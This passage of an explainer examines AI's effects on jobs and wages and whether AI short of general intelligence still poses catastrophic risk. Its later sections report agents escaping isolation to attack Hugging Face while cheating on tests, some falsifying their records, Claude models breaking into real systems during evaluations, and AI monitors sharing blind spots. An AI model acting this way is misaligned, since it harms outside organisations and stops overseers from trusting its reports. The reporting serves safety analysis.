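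However, "directionally correct" is a generous standard. Simon's 1965 forecast seems to meet it today, but would have badly misled anyone who planned for it to come true by 1985. A government could have one year or thirty to adapt, depending on the speed and scale of change. Williams's distinction is more useful for sorting the claims within the divergence argument. The expectation that machine abilities will stay uneven is a doubt about scale, and it fits much of the evidence. Kelly's 2017 claim that machines would never be general-purpose was a doubt about direction, and he has since dropped it.

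Williams concludes that sceptics have no conclusive argument, so they must allow that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Sarma and colleagues offer a practical way to do this without agreeing on a date. They recommend that governments prepare for several futures and choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider. For example, the assumptions behind the later dates would need revising if AI completed software projects of several weeks without help, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

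## If machines differ from people, will they replace them at work?

Kelly calls the alienness of AI its chief benefit, but machines unlike us can still take our jobs instead of working alongside us, because customers rarely care how a supplier produces a result. Engines have no legs or muscles, but they replaced horses because they could move loads, which was what farmers and hauliers paid for. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Electronic computers replaced human computers in the same way.

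### Complements and substitutes

People and machines are complements if cheaper machines raise the demand for human work, and substitutes if they lower it. Which they are depends on how customers respond to lower prices as well as on the technology. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for each document, and the price falls accordingly. If customers then order three times as many documents, translators will work 50% more hours. If they order only one and a half times as many, translators will work 25% fewer.

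*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of airline pilots. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but demand for air travel grew even faster, so airlines hired more pilots. Jet engines differ from pilots as much as tractors differ from horses, but pilots gained because flying still required them, whereas tractors left horses with almost nothing to do.

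### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists argue that people will have useful work even if machines are better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that makes every product more efficiently. The table applies the idea to a person and a machine that can each write and check reports.

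| | Reports per hour | Checks per hour | Reports given up for each check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The machine is 100 times as fast as the person at writing reports and 25 times as fast at doing checks. But in the time each takes to do one check, the machine could write two reports and the person only half a report, so the person should do the checks. If the person spends an hour doing two checks instead of writing one report, the machine saves 1/25 of an hour, in which it can write four more reports, for a net gain of three.

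This shows that giving the person work is worthwhile, but not that the work will pay well. If a machine hour costs $1, the machine can do the person's two checks for 4 cents, so an hour of the person's checking is worth at most 4 cents to an employer. An hour of the person's report writing would be worth only 1 cent.

Such a low wage needn't make the person poorer if prices fall just as far. A report now costs 1 cent, so an hour of checking buys four reports, when the person could previously have written only one. But machines may not make housing and food cheap, because both need land, and data centres also use land and electricity. If the owners of machines bid up the price of land and electricity, 4 cents an hour won't cover the rent. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some work too, but that work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

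If machines were scarce, the person could earn more, because the limit on their pay is 4% of what a machine hour is worth, which can be far more than it costs to run. Suppose there are too few machines to meet demand and customers will pay $5 for every report. An hour of machine time then earns $500, so using 1/25 of an hour for two checks would give up $20. An employer would pay a person up to $20 for those checks, even if the machine's running costs were still $1 an hour. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that limited computing power could keep human work valuable in this way. But if companies kept building machines until an hour sold for about what it cost to provide, pay would fall back towards 4 cents.

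AI is already cheap for some kinds of work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter article by early users of the model, describes Astra as an AI engineer that companies can hire for less than $6 an hour. At $6 per machine hour, the person in the example could earn at most 24 cents. The speeds in the table are invented, but even an AI that worked no faster than a person would limit the person's pay to $6 an hour for any work it did equally well.

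The limit doesn't apply where customers want a human to do the work. Chess programs have been better than the best players for about two decades, but spectators still follow human tournaments. Patients may likewise prefer human nurses, and parents human teachers. The number of people who could live on such work depends on how much everyone else would pay for it, and very few chess players make a living from tournaments.

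### What economists expect under AGI

Economists who model AGI disagree about wages largely because they make different assumptions about scarcity. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is a general version of the 4-cent rule. Wages don't have to fall to zero, but labour's share of total income does in the long run, because computing power keeps growing faster than the population.

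In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI takes over the simplest first. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually does all of them and wages collapse, perhaps after rising for years. If there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, wages can keep rising, as long as automation doesn't outpace investment.

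*Robot Arithmetic* (2019), by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, is more optimistic. They show that new technology raises average wages if labour is the only input in fixed supply and machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods. But land is also in fixed supply, so their result is least reliable for housing and food.

Only Korinek and Suh's second case gives the divergence argument much support. Even in that case, the argument holds only if people remain better at some tasks and others want to buy a lot of that work.

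### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, also argues from the difference between machines and people, but his argument is about what developers *should* build. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could imitate a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks such imitation became the field's goal and leads to a trap, in which workers lose bargaining power, first over pay and then in politics, as machines get better at imitating people. A government could still share out the wealth, but people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position if the owners of the machines later changed their minds. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners became powerful and mostly didn't.

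Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating human work creates less value than making new things possible. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have had clay pots, horse-drawn carts and bad medicine. We are richer than they were mostly because we have goods that didn't exist then, and producing new goods creates new work. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

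Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why companies replace people with machines even if having the two work together would be more profitable. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace one step in a process than to redesign all of it, and labour is usually their largest cost. American tax law also favours machines. When he wrote, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly criticises companies for defining productivity as finishing tasks faster instead of extending what people can do.

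The argument about bargaining power is convincing, but "human-like" is a poor name for the cause. A machine weakens workers' position when it produces what they produce, however it works inside. Brynjolfsson notes that AlphaZero's chess seemed "almost alien" to Hassabis, yet the program is a perfect substitute for a human player wherever only the quality of the moves matters. Brynjolfsson is right that developers could aim at tasks nobody can do now, but general models make it harder to aim only at those, because the same product can analyse a billion web pages and write the memo that a junior analyst used to write.

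His reassurance that whole jobs are hard to automate also predates present systems. He and two co-authors examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. In 2022 an AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but it couldn't do the other 26 tasks in the official description of the job, such as comforting a patient. AI still can't comfort a patient, but an employer doesn't need a machine that does all 27 tasks to hire fewer radiologists.

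### Do people and machines do better together?

Chess was long the favourite example of people and computers working together. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In an open tournament of this kind in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs won because they were good at choosing which program to trust and what to ask it. This skill became less useful as programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

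In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did worse at making decisions than at creating things, such as text. Combining the two also helped more when people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment, on classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

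A person and a machine that make different mistakes can do better together than the machine alone, but only if someone can tell often enough which of them is right. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of questions. If the doctor could always tell who was right, the pair would get 98%. If the doctor settled disagreements by tossing a coin, they would get 85%, which is worse than the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the doctor has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99%, that threshold rises to 96%, and the possible improvement is smaller.

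Trials with language models fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently overruled or ignored much of its good advice. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. That is good for the person who has the AI, but an employer could also see it as a reason to employ one person instead of two.

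AI's effect on programmers' speed has changed with the tools. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, though they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the trial with later tools, returning developers seemed about 18% faster with AI, although the data were also compatible with no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. All these trials used models much weaker than Astra, so they are better evidence about why teams of people and AI fail than about what such teams can do now.

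### The human part of a proof

In theoretical computer science, as in the imaginary report-writing business, a machine has produced work and a person has checked it. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. It could show how to join a group of towns with the least cable. Researchers had wanted for decades to find one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. They already had a method that missed linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist.

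On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson adds that his wife had spent about two years on the problem.

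People had a larger part in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), which is about a related problem. They developed the main ideas in discussion with Astra, then verified that everything was correct and original. Experts were useful in both cases, but neither case shows that they will always be needed for checking. Aaronson says that on the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He considers that a higher standard than journals normally demand.

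If computers take over verification too, the work of simplifying and explaining results would remain, because people would still want to understand them. It isn't clear that universities would pay as many mathematicians to do it. AI can also explain things, and the people most able to judge its explanations are those who once learned to find proofs themselves.

### Can AI do paid remote work?

Whole projects are a harder test of replacement than exam questions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An AI succeeds on a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

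The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about twice the rate for its Opus 4.8. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked good at first glance, but judges objected to the crude prongs holding the stone. In another example, GPT-5.5 was asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model, but it made a poor model and then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead.

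Whether replacing people is worthwhile depends on cost as well as success rate. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, far less than the $580 an average project cost a client. But if a client had to pay for every attempt and could use only 15.8% of the results, each usable project would cost up to $950, plus the time spent checking which results were usable. At a success rate of 50%, each would cost up to $300. Replacement can therefore become worthwhile quite suddenly, when a machine that was always cheap becomes reliable enough. Clients would reach that point sooner if they gave AI only the kinds of project it does well.

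AI also has difficulty checking the work. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, but an automated judge accepted 17.9% because it couldn't reliably open the files in professional software and inspect them. People therefore still have the comparative advantage in checking here, as in the example. But machines already do some of the checking, since the testers improved the results by having one AI criticise another's work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

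On these projects, unlike on METR's software tasks, the success rate didn't fall as the time a professional needed went up. Current models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game in real time, which skilled people do quickly. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which remote jobs are most at risk.

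Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers completely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this index and similar ones are well defined and self-contained. Someone has already found out what the client wants. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models had to find the context for themselves, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. That wouldn't be enough to replace an employee, but an employee who had to do only the rest might get through much more work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) observes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

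### Jobs and hiring so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It had grown by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that language models could do or speed up.

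Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no similar gap. Employers seem to have made the change mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has hardly moved. Competition from machines may thus reduce hiring before it lowers wages, unlike in the textbook example.

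These figures also provide a direct test of whether machines that differ from people will complement them at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Claude is equally unlike a person in both groups, so that difference can't explain why it substitutes for people in some occupations and complements them in others. How people use it and what the job consists of must matter more. Young workers may have fared worse because AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

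Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and could have cut hiring in the same occupations. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than the rest. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and excluding technology companies and computer occupations doesn't eliminate it.

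Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The exposed occupations were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, so it may partly reflect a bad job market for graduates, although AI could be causing that too. The gap is also larger in their payroll data, which overrepresent big companies, than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

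In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 exposed occupations they studied. Denmark has different employment laws, and their data end before AI agents became useful, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A real decline among young workers could also be hard to see in totals. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), early-career workers made up only 7.4% of the payroll sample, and seven of the lab's 12 indicators for the whole economy showed no evidence of transformation by May.

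Surveys of businesses suggest that AI has had a small negative effect on employment. In a 2026 S&P Global survey, the share of companies reporting that AI had reduced their staff over the past year was five percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had increased their staff. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive balance. Large companies were more pessimistic, while small and medium-sized ones still expected to add staff. The survey counted companies, not jobs, and managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

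OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours than other projects. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The finding also doesn't show that freelancers have more work overall, because clients who now do small jobs themselves with ChatGPT never advertise them.

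Comparing companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't can help researchers identify the cause. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did this for American companies in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), and found that adopters cut back on junior staff but not senior staff. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer graduates have more reason to adopt it. A better test would require some companies to get the technology before others almost at random, but nearly all of them can now buy it on the same day.

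## Is AI less dangerous if it never becomes humanlike or fully general?

Kelly was answering people who feared that superhuman machines would take over. People who doubt that AGI or a singularity is coming often go further and conclude that AI poses no risk of catastrophe at all. This follows only if a catastrophe would require a generally superior machine.

### What each kind of catastrophe requires

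Researchers classify catastrophic AI risks in many ways, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes these classifications as fairly subjective. One scheme separates *decisive* risks, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from *accumulative* ones, in which harms build up gradually and erode political and economic institutions. Asking which abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe is a more useful way to judge the doubters' conclusion.

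| Catastrophe | What the AI must be able to do | What people could contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Outdo people at nearly everything that matters in a struggle for control | Little, unless the AI tricks or persuades them |
| Cyberattack on vital services | Find and exploit flaws in software | The target and the money |
| Biological weapon | Give expert advice on biology | Materials, equipment and laboratory work |
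| Concentration of power | Do the work of enough soldiers, officials or analysts | The orders |
| Many AI systems acting together | Do skilled work and communicate | Access to computers, perhaps by mistake |

Among the dangers of AI, only a takeover by a superintelligence requires a machine that is generally superior to humans. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, makes a takeover more worrying, but only if such a machine can exist. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and concentrated power don't require one, because a person can supply the abilities the AI lacks. For example, an AI that can never learn to work in a laboratory could still help a person with laboratory skills make a biological weapon.

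A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. An AI that did enough of their work would make their refusal matter less, much as Brynjolfsson fears workers will lose bargaining power.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability doesn't mention generality, so a model that could do nothing else would still meet it. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

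### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for worrying less about catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge. Like Kelly, they deny that intelligence forms a single scale, but they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can stop capable machines from gaining too much of it.

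Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. This caution is sensible. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics, which they would do only after suspecting an infection. Electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads as slowly, governments will have time to notice problems and regulate.

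Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions should be responsible for controlling AI. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and giving each system only the access its task requires. They don't rely on models having good values, or on a person approving every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an AI couldn't easily talk its overseers into giving up control.

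They argue that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model. A marketer and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email, so training the model to refuse bad requests will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, as better measurements did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took instructions this literally would fail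 in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them because that was quicker, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

None of this implies that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. The doubters therefore conclude much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

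They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI. They admit that this choice involves a conflict. Making AI widely available helps defenders and spreads power, but would be dangerous if someone could build an uncontrollable superintelligence. Restricting AI guards against that danger but concentrates power in a few companies and governments.

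### Replies, and a concession

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society can give speculative risks a low priority. The last claim is the easiest to challenge, because a speculative risk may turn out to be either zero or large. Astronomers took the asteroid 2024 YR4 seriously when its chance of impact was 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor do want research to reduce the uncertainty, but that doesn't settle what a government should do before the results arrive.

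*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the policies may be right and that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. Their 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explained that their argument about slow adoption concerned the labour market, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

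This concession weakens the reassurance considerably. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for ordinary work may be just as slow to adopt it for defence, while a criminal can start using it immediately. Slow adoption protects hospital staff from losing their jobs but leaves the hospital's computers exposed to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk.

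Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience, because they doubt that restrictions can hold. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. As a precedent, they cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which anyone can download and which have been much better than unaided people for years. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

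The precedent is only partly reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that governments have invested little in resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate. They therefore show how society could cope with dangerous AI, but not that it is ready to.

### The evidence of 2026

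In December the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Its earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak point, but Zero Energy had none and its security was stronger. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168.

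The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. But the institute also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

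Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less uniform results. Astra solved 86 of 226 hard security challenges, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but it still failed most of them.

These results matter for resilience because defences have to improve as fast as attacks do. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but models beat it the first time they tried. This happened only eight months after the institute first reported that a model had completed an easier network.

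The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence about many systems acting together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

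Together, the agents achieved things that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had launched them on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on ARC-AGI-3 and never solved Zero Energy. A group of AI systems can therefore do real damage even if none of them is a superintelligence. METR's account is incomplete because its data missed some of the communication, and because it had to analyse more than a thousand very long records using AI agents that were often unreliable. The harm was far from catastrophic, though one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

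Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. It later found a fourth case. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. At first Anthropic thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation.

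In September, after a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. For the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers reran the model from points in the original record with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The mistaken internet connection does not explain all of this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it access.

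These incidents offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic believes its four cases wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. The models also stuck to their assigned exercises and didn't try to hide what they had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and had expected unsafe systems to fail in less critical settings first. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, the systems harmed outsiders during the tests. Some of the Hugging Face agents also falsified parts of their own records, which makes audits less useful. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

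### How unlikeness adds to the danger

People judge one another partly by analogy with themselves. If a colleague gives sensible reasons and passes difficult exams, we assume they won't make absurd mistakes or ignore obvious facts. This analogy is a poor guide to an intelligence that is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. Anthropic, which knows its models better than any customer could, now says it made too strong claims about what they believed based on their written reasoning.

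The agents' motives at Hugging Face were also hard to foresee. A company can anticipate human intruders by asking who would profit from its data, but these agents were looking for clues about the test they were taking. They had already found a simpler way to cheat but rejected it because they expected a further check on how they had got their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check, so the simpler method would have worked.

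AI's differences from humans also make tests less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip example assumes that behaviour in minor jobs predicts behaviour in important ones. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal misalignment this severe, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The earlier tests had revealed milder forms of the same tendencies, as when a model made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business, but they didn't show how far a model would go.

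This problem seems to be worse for behaviour than for ability. A model's mathematics score predicts its programming skill fairly well, but nobody has found a comparable link between its honesty in conversation and its restraint during a long technical task. Tests in simulations can also be less reliable when the model recognises the simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

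Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several layers of defence, which work best when they fail in different cases. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both, but this rises to 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5. Models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the AI it watches. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A human reviewer is less likely to share a model's blind spots because people and machines differ, though no human could read every record.

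### When gaps give people leverage

Lasting weaknesses in AI would make a takeover harder. An AI that can't repair power stations or manufacture chips depends on people who can, and they could withhold their help. This is the best safety argument for divergence, but it has little direct evidence because most tests of AI leave out physical work.

An AI's weakness offers protection only if an attack requires the ability it lacks. Current models can't transcribe music, for example, but that doesn't make a bank more secure. The protection is greater if an accomplice can't easily supply the missing ability. Biological weapons may be the best example, because an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to intervene at these steps. A cyberattack has fewer physical steps, so governments have fewer places to intervene.

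Weaknesses in judgement are a less dependable safeguard. The Hugging Face agents wasted much of their effort because of a false belief about the scoring, but that belief also helped cause the attack. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance.

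Gaps may also close quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, never failed in a completed run. If there is no intelligence explosion, defenders will have more time between such jumps, which will help only if they use it to prepare.

Security researchers can look for the gaps that matter by testing each stage of an attack separately. According to Thesis9, the AI Security Institute's next version of Zero Energy will start some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside it. If models consistently fail from outside but succeed from inside, defenders will know that extra effort would help most in keeping them out.
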